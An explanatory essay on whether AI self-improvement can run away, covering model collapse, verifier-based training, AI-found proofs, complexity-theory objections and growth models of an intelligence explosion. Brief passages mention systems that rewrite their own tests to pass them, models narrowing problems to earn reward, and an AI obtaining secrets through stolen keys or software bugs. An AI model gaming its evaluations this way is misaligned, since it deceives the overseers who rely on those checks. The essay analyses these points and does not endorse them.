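When language models train on their own text, they have no final score to learn from, and a result from information theory limits what this training can achieve.

Suppose a faulty sensor reports the result of a fair coin flip correctly 90% of the time. Its report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin, while a perfect report would carry one bit. If a second device copies the report, also with 90% accuracy, the copy agrees with the coin 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no device whose only input is the report can produce more information about the coin than that. A second sensor observing the coin directly could add information, because two independent reports together carry 0.74 bits.

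In general, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. If X is some fact about the world, Y is the text a model has learned from, and Z is a successor trained on that model's output, the successor can't contain more information about X than the original text did.

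The inequality sets a limit on how much information a learner can extract from its data, but doesn't measure how much the learner has already extracted. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of a list with a single 1 at an unknown position. If the list has 1,024 cells, it contains 10 bits of information about the position. A learner with time to check only half the cells gets 5.5 bits on average, while one that checks them all gets the full 10. More computation therefore extracts more information from the same data, up to the limit. Current models are probably well below that limit, so the inequality alone gives little reason to expect their progress to stop soon.

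### Zenil's argument

Zenil and his colleagues therefore rest their case on something else, the lack of any standard by which a successor would count as better.

Language models normally learn by assigning a probability to each possible next word and lowering their average surprise at the words that actually follow. If a model Q wrote the training text, the average surprise of its successor R is

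H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Here H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's output, which R can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R's probabilities differ from Q's. D(Q‖R) is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If Q answers some question wrong 30% of the time, an exact copy will too.

Real training is imperfect, so successors do change, but nothing ensures that the changes are improvements. Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-training alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, and that judging the changes requires something other than the model's own output.

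A steady supply of outside data is one possible way to correct the errors of a model trained on its own output. The share of outside data can shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough. Suppose each generation trains on a mix of outside data and its predecessor's output. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the initial error falls to 1% of its original size after 99 generations and continues towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever. In general, the initial error disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit.

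Even in the favourable case, the model only converges on the outside data, so if people wrote that data, it ends up imitating them. To do better than people, it needs a test that distinguishes better answers from typical ones.

Zenil and colleagues don't regard AlphaZero as a counterexample, because the rules of the game stay fixed regardless of what the network learns. They say the same of programs tested against trusted benchmarks and proofs verified by a proof checker. A system that runs its own experiments, for example, could work without human involvement and still not be closed in their sense.

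Another test of the idea used 48 short hidden rules, chosen from a collection of 11,250, that each generate a sequence of bits. A learner saw the first eight bits of a sequence and then went through 14 cycles, accepting one more bit in each.

| Source of each new bit | Later bits predicted correctly | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
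| The true sequence, at the position the learner was least sure about | 100% | 100% |

The learner that trained on its own guesses always agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so it had no internal sign of error. However, the experiment is weak support for the wider argument because the outside source, which the paper calls a verifier, supplied correct answers instead of judging the learner's proposals. Fourteen well-chosen bits can single out one of 11,250 possibilities, so success was almost guaranteed.

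The paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, the paper's term for building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them. Any neural network that does this would qualify, and the paper says that leading developers have begun to combine language models with such methods. The argument is sound for a model that only imitates itself, but it is much weaker when applied to AI developers, who already have their models run code and check answers.

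### Model collapse

Imitation is also imperfect, and its errors tend to do harm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the best-known result, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and the models eventually degenerated, a process researchers call model collapse.

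Suppose a language has two equally common words. Each generation of a model produces 100 words, and the next generation learns its word frequencies only from those. By chance, one word might appear 54 times and the other 46. The next generation then produces the first word with probability 54%, so its own sample varies around 54% instead of 50%. If a word is ever missing from a sample, the next generation learns a frequency of zero for it, and no later generation produces it again.

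Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn words differ. They show that each generation loses, on average, 1/N of its diversity, where N is the number of words in the sample. With 100 words, the average loss is 1% per generation.

Other researchers found that the result changes if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. In the toy language, the first new batch makes up half of the combined data, the next a third, and the one after that a quarter, so each shifts the frequencies less than the one before. The average losses are 1/400, 1/900, 1/1,600 and so on, which total less than 0.7% however many generations follow.

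| Generations | Average diversity if new text replaces the old | Average diversity if all text is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.497 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.497 |

Real training is far messier than this, but experiments also show a difference between replacing the original data and adding to it. Model collapse is therefore not a strong argument against self-improvement, since developers have no reason to throw away their original data. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. Nobody has yet established how little outside input is enough, and keeping the old data only preserves what the models already had.

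### Training with automatic checkers

If a program can check the model's answers, it can filter out the wrong ones before training. A method called STaR has a model attempt many problems, trains it on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and makes 20,000 attempts. Training on all of them would leave its success rate at 10%. A checker can pick out the 2,000 or so correct attempts, and a model trained only on those should do better. But if the model succeeded only once in a million attempts, the 20,000 would probably contain no correct answer. The model still has to find correct answers before a checker can select them, and as with Levin's universal search, a blind search soon takes too much computation.

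Some recent systems also write their own problems. Chen and colleagues describe two of them, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a single starting model learns both to set problems and to solve them, with no human-written tasks. The problems are meant to be at the edge of what the solver can do. This works very well where a program can check the answers, as in coding and formal mathematics. These systems are the closest equivalent of AlphaZero among language models, although their starting model was already trained on a vast amount of human text.

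Training can collapse even when the checker is reliable. In one study of training on code, which based rewards on verified results, the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version didn't prevent this. Other problems come from what the checker leaves out. Checking only final answers lets through lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, and models that set problems tend to settle on a narrow range that earns the reward.

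In some experiments, models improved without any outside check, which seems to contradict Zenil's argument. In one, a model got better at mathematics, science and coding by judging its own solutions and training on those it approved. In another, researchers restricted a model to its more likely choices, and it improved at coding just by training on the resulting output. The filter and the restriction changed what the models learned from, so neither model was imitating itself exactly. The models probably became more consistent at things they could already do some of the time. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the information was already in the models. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the limit of such gains.

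Models that judge themselves also tend to reinforce their own errors. One group found that rewards based on a model's confidence favour the mistakes it is most sure of. In another study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, though a single outside check in the third round raised it again. Using a related model as the judge may not help much. Zenil and colleagues found some exploratory evidence that models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families.

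### Proof search

Like AlphaZero, a mathematician can make progress without any new data. A simple program can in principle find a proof of any provable statement by running a proof checker on every possible text in order of length and printing the first valid proof of the statement. The axioms and the statement determine that proof, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined length of the checker, the axioms, the statement and a short loop, however long the proof is.

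The search would take far too long, because a one-page proof of 2,000 8-bit characters is one of about 10^4,800 possible texts of that length. A proof contains almost nothing new for an observer with unlimited time, who could derive it from the axioms, but it may save any other observer more work than could be done in the lifetime of the universe.

A striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's AI model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the research while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, taking on more of the work over time. An earlier attempt by Claude did not settle the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it produced a new partial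 result.

The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proof, and that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, certified that the statement and proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

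Checking the proof was far easier than finding it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes and another took just over three.

A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that one too. It is less than half a per cent as long as the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary for establishing the result. The length of a proof is thus a poor guide to how much the theorem requires. The shorter version would still be hopeless to find by exhaustive search, because at 40 characters a line it has about 24 million bits, and there are more than 10^7,000,000 texts of that length.

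The bound on Kolmogorov complexity applies to the first proof in the exhaustive list. The published proof is probably a different one, so it might take many more bits to describe. But the first proof is enough to show that a major discovery doesn't have to add much Kolmogorov complexity to what people already had.

In searching for the proof, Claude drew on what it had learned from human mathematics and could build on Mathlib. This is consistent with Achille and Soatto's result that information shared with the solution shortens the search. Finding the proof didn't by itself make Claude a better mathematician. That would require training a model on the results, as some systems already do with proofs that a checker has accepted.

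### Who or what decides what counts as better

Chen and colleagues rank checkers by reliability, with proof checkers first, followed by tests that run a program, trained models that act as judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. Across the papers they surveyed, systems with more reliable checkers improved more. They describe this as a pattern they noticed rather than a measured law, but the cases here fit it well.

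| Loop | What judges a change | What that judge can't assess |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | the rules, which determine who won | anything outside the game |
| Language model imitating its own text | nothing except similarity to the previous model | whether the text is true or useful |
| Language model with an automatic checker | tests or known answers | qualities that the tests don't cover |
| Proof search | a proof checker | whether a theorem is worth proving, or its proof easy to understand |

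In the Riemann case, people still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, considered the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human yet understood it. Guidance on which ideas to pursue over the six weeks came from Alpöge and, increasingly, from Claude, not from the checker.

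An AI that improves across many fields can't rely on one fixed evaluator. Zenil and colleagues consider evaluation the hard part, because a system that also rewrites its own tests may simply make them easier to pass. Some researchers now let agents and their evaluators develop together, but it is too early to know whether that corrects errors or compounds them. AI models already have difficulty judging research plans. In SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers, all twelve leading models tested tended to overestimate how sound the plans were.

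A self-improving system also has to choose what to learn next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this an open problem and ask whether past progress can guide the choice. They model learning as the fall of K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, as t increases. Under their assumptions about which strings are likely, the chance of another sharp drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, so a system should move on from data that has stopped yielding progress. Experiments with three kinds of simple program, including Rule 110, support this. But logically deep strings are exactly those for which a large drop comes after a very long time, so a system that followed this advice would abandon them too early.

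## The argument that hard problems rule out rapid self-improvement

A system with good data and a reliable checker still has to find a better design. Some critics of the intelligence explosion use results from complexity theory to argue that this search gets harder so quickly that each round of self-improvement must achieve less than the one before.

### How the work grows

An algorithm's worst-case running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. The table gives the largest n for which a computer can always finish within a trillion steps, and within a million times as many.

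| Worst-case steps | Largest size in 10^12 steps | Largest size in 10^18 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10^12 | 10^18 | a million times larger |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion | a thousand times larger |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million | a hundred times larger |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 | 20 units larger |
| n! | 14 | 19 | 5 units larger |

If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps to solve, a million times more computing increases the largest solvable size by only about 20, because each extra unit of size doubles the work and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million.

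P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. Brute force on the same problem may be far slower. In *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, Aaronson (2026) gives the example of pairing off equal numbers of men and women so that everyone gets a willing partner. With 20 of each, brute force may have to check all 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible pairings, while a standard algorithm needs only on the order of 20³ = 8,000 steps.

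The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One of them is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2^n possible choices.

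A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates quickly into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Both 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, are NP-hard. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in polynomial time.

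### Naam's square law

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, made the argument against rapid self-improvement in two guest posts on another novelist's blog. Hertling replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (February 2014) that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet protein folding, drug simulation and the design of new materials were still hard when he wrote. Solving the exact equations is hopeless for more than a few electrons. The fastest approximate methods take on the order of N² steps and are the least accurate. Naam then supposes,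 by analogy, that designing intelligence is an N² problem too.

The analogy is weak. If the computing required grows as N², a trillion times more computing is enough for systems a million times larger, so this growth can't be the main reason chemistry stayed hard. The loss of accuracy is a better explanation. Naam also gives no evidence that the difficulty of designing an AI grows the same way.

His original post concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

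The quoted passage doesn't include the calculation, but the 70% figure follows if a team with an ability of 1 can build only an AI with an ability of 1. An AI with an ability of 2 does twice as much work as the team in the same time. Because the work required grows as the square of the ability, that AI can build a successor with an ability of √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But this assumption contradicts Naam's example, in which the team had already built an AI with an ability of 2.

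The updated post gives a different figure. Building an AI with an ability of 2 takes 2² = 4 units of work, which the team did in one round. The AI is twice as able as the team, so it does 8 units in its own round and builds a successor with an ability of √8, or about 2.83, which is an improvement of about 40%. The next successor is 19% better, and ability approaches a ceiling of 4, twice that of the first AI.

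This ceiling depends on two assumptions. One is that every generation has the same amount of computing. The other is that each AI has to be designed from zero, as if its predecessor's design were of no use. Changing either assumption removes the ceiling:

| Generation | Designed from zero, fixed computing | Builds on the previous design, fixed computing | Designed from zero, computing doubles each generation |
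|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5.08 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.00 | about 20 | 2,048 |
| Ceiling | 4 | none | none |

In the middle column, an AI needs only enough computing to cover the difference between the old square and the new one. Ability then rises indefinitely by nearly 2 units per generation, although the percentage gains shrink. If computing doubles each generation, ability doubles too, even under the square law and with every design starting from zero.

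Naam's second post, which Gwern also quotes, says its curves exclude general hardware improvements but include any hardware the AI designs for itself. That might cover better chips, but not buying more of them.

The argument is stronger if the difficulty grows exponentially, which Naam considers quite possible. Suppose each extra unit of ability multiplies the work by e, about 2.7. With fixed computing power, designs that start from zero then have a ceiling of about 3.15 units. Even if computing power doubles each generation, each new AI eventually adds only about 0.7 units. But nobody has defined a unit of ability, and estimating how quickly the difficulty grows requires growth models based on data.

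Naam also cites Intel as a superhuman system that improves itself. Tens of thousands of people use Intel's chips to design better chips, and he observes that the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that a feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. It is also evidence against a ceiling at one doubling, since Intel went through many doublings while its resources grew.

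None of these calculations specifies how long a round takes. If each round took a week, even Naam's capped series would, within a month, nearly double the ability of an AI that already outperformed its whole team. His argument is therefore about whether the gains are unbounded, and does little to show whether they are sudden. Gwern points out that Good never required endless improvement, because it would be enough for the process to stop well above the human level.

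### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when the problem is small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
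5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will have only small consequences in total.

He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of steps 1 to 5 questionable or false.

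Step 1 relies on results about exact solutions in the worst case, and practical cases are often much easier. Researchers have solved a travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities, finding the shortest of more than 10^386,000 possible round trips. Gwern also cites a planning program that solved a logical problem of the same type as 3-SAT, with almost 20 million variables, in 14.5 seconds. A brute-force search could handle at most 59 variables in 10^18 steps.

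Such successes depend on patterns in the particular problem. Finding a ChaCha20 key can also be written as a problem of this type, with far fewer variables, but no known method can solve it. Both cases are instances of the same NP-hard problem, so NP-hardness can't be used to tell them apart.

Many tasks also don't need the exact best answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that would add less than five kilometres. Naam cautions that approximate answers can be wrong, which matters for an AI redesigning itself. This risk is a good reason to test a successor before using it, but it doesn't show that the AI must find the best possible design.

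Approximation also has limits, and they became firmer in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method guarantees. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more. This limit applies to the worst case, however, and a method can do much better on most of the networks that people actually need to divide.

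Gwern argues against step 3 that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. If one agent is a million times faster than another, it can solve an n² problem a thousand times larger in the same time. The faster agent can also acquire more machines. These objections are much weaker for a problem that really takes 2^n steps, where a million times more computing raises the largest solvable n by only about 20.

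He replies to step 4 that small advantages often bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that saves 1% or 2% on its routes may greatly raise its profit, because profit margins in shipping are thin. Both examples involve competition, however, and a slightly better solution may be worth only slightly more where nobody is competing.

He also objects to step 5, because advantages accumulate over repeated contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, then the strongest human player in history. That difference implies Komodo would win about 94% of single games but about 99.8% of five-game matches.

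The argument also doesn't account for how many copies of an AI could be made. Training a champion Go player takes 15 years or more, but making another copy of AlphaZero requires only another computer. Millions of copies of a human-level AI could change the world even if none of them could solve a larger travelling-salesman problem than a person can.

Gwern accepts that returns probably diminish. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and he doubts that behaviour becomes more complex in proportion. Yet human brains have had enormous consequences. The comparison is crude, but it shows that large effects are possible despite diminishing returns.

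### What happened to protein folding

Naam's example turned out easier than he expected. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind international test. For about two thirds of them, its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape using patterns learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined and comparisons with related proteins, rather than by solving the exact equations of quantum mechanics. Even simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, but those results cover every possible chain of amino acids. Natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, and many fold through ordinary chemistry in less than a second, so they are probably not the worst cases.

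AlphaFold 2 succeeded on only one of the tasks that Naam listed. Knowing a protein's shape, for example, isn't enough to predict how a drug will behave in the body.

### Does P ≠ NP limit software?

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP is irrelevant to the difference between people and machines, because it would limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution. A proof that P = NP might bring such robots sooner but wouldn't guarantee them.

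Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, did expect hard problems to protect people's jobs. In another passage in Gwern's essay, he argues that people who can advance the hardest areas of mathematics need never fear a lack of work. But he also mentions that AI programs already played chess and Go at superhuman levels. Gwern notes that those games are computationally hard in the same way, yet computers still beat people at them.

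Some participants in online debates about AI risk argue more narrowly that a strong form of P ≠ NP would limit improvements in software. Designing circuits and managing memory involve NP-hard problems, such as variants of the travelling salesman problem. A self-improving AI might soon find the best feasible methods for these problems and then have little left to gain. One defender conceded that the limits would matter much less for an AI that could also build new hardware, and presented the argument as a reason for more research. Opponents replied that the limits may be so far above human ability that they make no practical difference.

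The defence relied partly on strong versions of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Growth at a rate such as 2^√n would be too slow to satisfy it. At 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^10,000.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations that their AI models had found independently. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm, which counts the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in less than exponential time, using polynomial memory. A proof in Lean establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that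 it is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

However, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, which no computer could store. Refuting the conjecture removed one of the barriers that people had cited as a limit on self-improvement, but this algorithm made no practical program faster.

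*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation also doesn't show that P equals NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the refutation. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he raised it to 96% after both companies proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The P versus NP problem remained publicly unsolved five days later, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished results.

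VP ≠ VNP is a proved hardness result, and it shows how narrow such results can be. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by a formula much like the one for the determinant. No polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of every table exactly. But when the table has no negative entries, a randomised method from 2001 can approximate the permanent in polynomial time to within any chosen percentage.

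### Spanning trees and the cost of reading the input

For some problems, mathematicians have proved how fast the best possible algorithm is, to within a constant factor. One is the minimum spanning tree problem. Given a network of n points and m possible links, where each link has a weight, the problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points.

Suppose there are four towns, and the possible roads are A–B at a cost of 1, B–C at 2, A–C at 3, C–D at 4 and B–D at 5. A simple method goes through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and accepts each one unless it would close a loop. It accepts A–B and B–C, rejects A–C, accepts C–D and rejects B–D, for a total cost of 7.

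This problem is in P, although brute force would be impractical. With 20 points and a link between every pair, there are 20^18, or about 2.6 × 10^23, ways to connect them without a loop. The simple method doesn't try them all, and it spends most of its time sorting the links.

Any algorithm has to read the costs. One that ignored the cost of B–D would give the same answer whether that road cost 5 or 1. But at a cost of 1, B–D should replace C–D, which lowers the total from 7 to 4. The same argument applies to every link in a loop, so on networks where most links are in loops, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to m.

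The table compares several algorithms with this floor. It uses a network of 100 million points and a billion links, and ignores constant factors:

| Algorithm | Growth in steps | Size of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Borůvka, 1926 | m log n | about 27 billion |
| Karger, Klein and Tarjan, 1995, using random choices | m on average | 1 billion |
| Chazelle, 2000, without random choices | m × α | at most 4 billion |
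| Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026, without random choices | m | 1 billion |
| Floor for every algorithm | m | 1 billion |

The α in Chazelle's bound is the inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In a common version, its first four values are 1, 3, 7 and 61, and the fifth has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe. The inverse therefore grows extremely slowly. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

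*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song in November 2026, removed this factor. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

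It was a major theoretical result, but it improves on Chazelle's bound by at most a factor of four on any real network, and differences in constant factors could easily outweigh that gain.

In one sense, a fast enough algorithm had existed since 2002. According to *Minimum Spanning Tree*, a page that tracks the best known bounds, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published an algorithm that was provably optimal up to a constant factor, but people knew only that its running time lay between m and m × α. The AI's discovery showed that a linear-time algorithm exists, so theirs must take linear time too.

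No future AI can find an algorithm for this problem whose number of steps grows more slowly than m. An AI could still reduce the constant factor or divide the work among more processors, because the lower bound applies to the total number of steps, not to elapsed time.

### How much room is left

Other well-known methods turned out to be further from their lower bounds. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports two more results that OpenAI published on 24 November.

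One result settles how fast a computer can multiply matrices. Strassen's 1969 method takes on the order of n^2.81 steps for two n-by-n matrices, and OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^2.25 is about 170 times smaller than n^2.81, ignoring constants. The two matrices have only 2n² entries, so the time needed to read them would have suggested too low a minimum.

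The other result concerns the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes on the order of n log n steps, and no method had improved on that for more than 60 years. OpenAI's algorithm takes about n√(log n), and a matching proof shows that no algorithm of the same general type can do better. For a million data points, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. Anyone who had inferred from the long lack of progress that n log n was the minimum would have been wrong. Whether either method is faster in practice will depend on how well it runs on real hardware.

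Hardness results limit programs that must solve every case of a well-defined problem, either exactly or with guaranteed accuracy. Designing a better AI has no agreed input of size n, and any useful improvement counts as a success, so it isn't a problem of that form. Training a neural network comes closer, and Gwern includes it among the tasks that people cite as computationally hard. Finding the best possible settings for a network is NP-hard in the worst case, but developers only need good settings, which they find by making many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors.

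Encryption is probably the clearest case in which hardness could stop a very capable AI. If the ChaCha20 cipher is secure, even a system a million times faster than today's computers can't find the key. But an AI could try to obtain secret messages without breaking the underlying mathematics. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, including using stolen keys, exploiting software bugs and tampering with computers in the post.

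To argue that hardness limits software improvements, someone would have to show that current methods are already close to the best possible for the tasks that matter in AI research. Methods can be that close, as with spanning trees, where the previous bound was within a factor of four of the lower bound. But nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the work needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so we can't tell from complexity theory whether better software could still reduce that work by a factor of two or a million.

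## Growth models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Complexity theory can't determine how fast AI will improve, so forecasters use equations in which the speed of improvement depends on how capable AI already is. Researchers have also begun to measure that speed inside AI companies.

### When growth reaches infinity

Let A be a measure of an AI's ability, and suppose it grows at a rate of k × A^r, where k is a constant. The table assumes that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.5 per year.

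| Exponent r | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 3 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.5 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.1 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.5 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 | after 4 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | – | after 2 years |

Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is below 1. When r is above 1, ability passes every finite level by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The five curves are still close together after a year, so telling them apart early would require very accurate measurements.

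Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a latest possible date. If capability starts at I₀ and grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, the singularity comes no later than

I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

With I₀ = 1 and a = 0.5, the singularity occurs after 4 years for p = 1.5 and after 20 years for p = 1.1. If p is at most 1 and a stays below some fixed limit, no singularity can occur.

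Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought. If ability A grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Ability reaches infinity in finite time only if these times, added up from the starting level upwards, have a finite total. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite. The logarithm of A then doubles at regular intervals, so ability might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million, with the same wait each time.

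Economists derive the exponent r from a model of research. In this model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of the technology's level also divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, because the easier ideas have already been found. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. Then r is 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential if λ exceeds β.

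The A in that model stands for efficiency. The Forethought paper points out that the result is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which can happen without any increase in intelligence.

### The time each generation takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

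If the generation time never falls below some minimum, ability can't reach infinity in finite time, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, if ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it is finite after every generation. The continuous version of this rule does reach infinity in finite time.

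The paper proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in ability do not. For example, if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months.

Now suppose no generation can take less than a month. The first six take 6, 4.2, 2.94, 2.06, 1.44 and 1.01 months, so the minimum takes effect from the seventh. The table assumes that each generation doubles ability:

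| Months elapsed | Every generation takes 6 months | Each takes 70% as long, no minimum | Each takes 70% as long, minimum of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 8 times | 64 times | 64 times |
| 20 | 8 times | infinite | 256 times |
| 24 | 16 times | – | 4,096 times |
| 36 | 64 times | – | about 17 million times |

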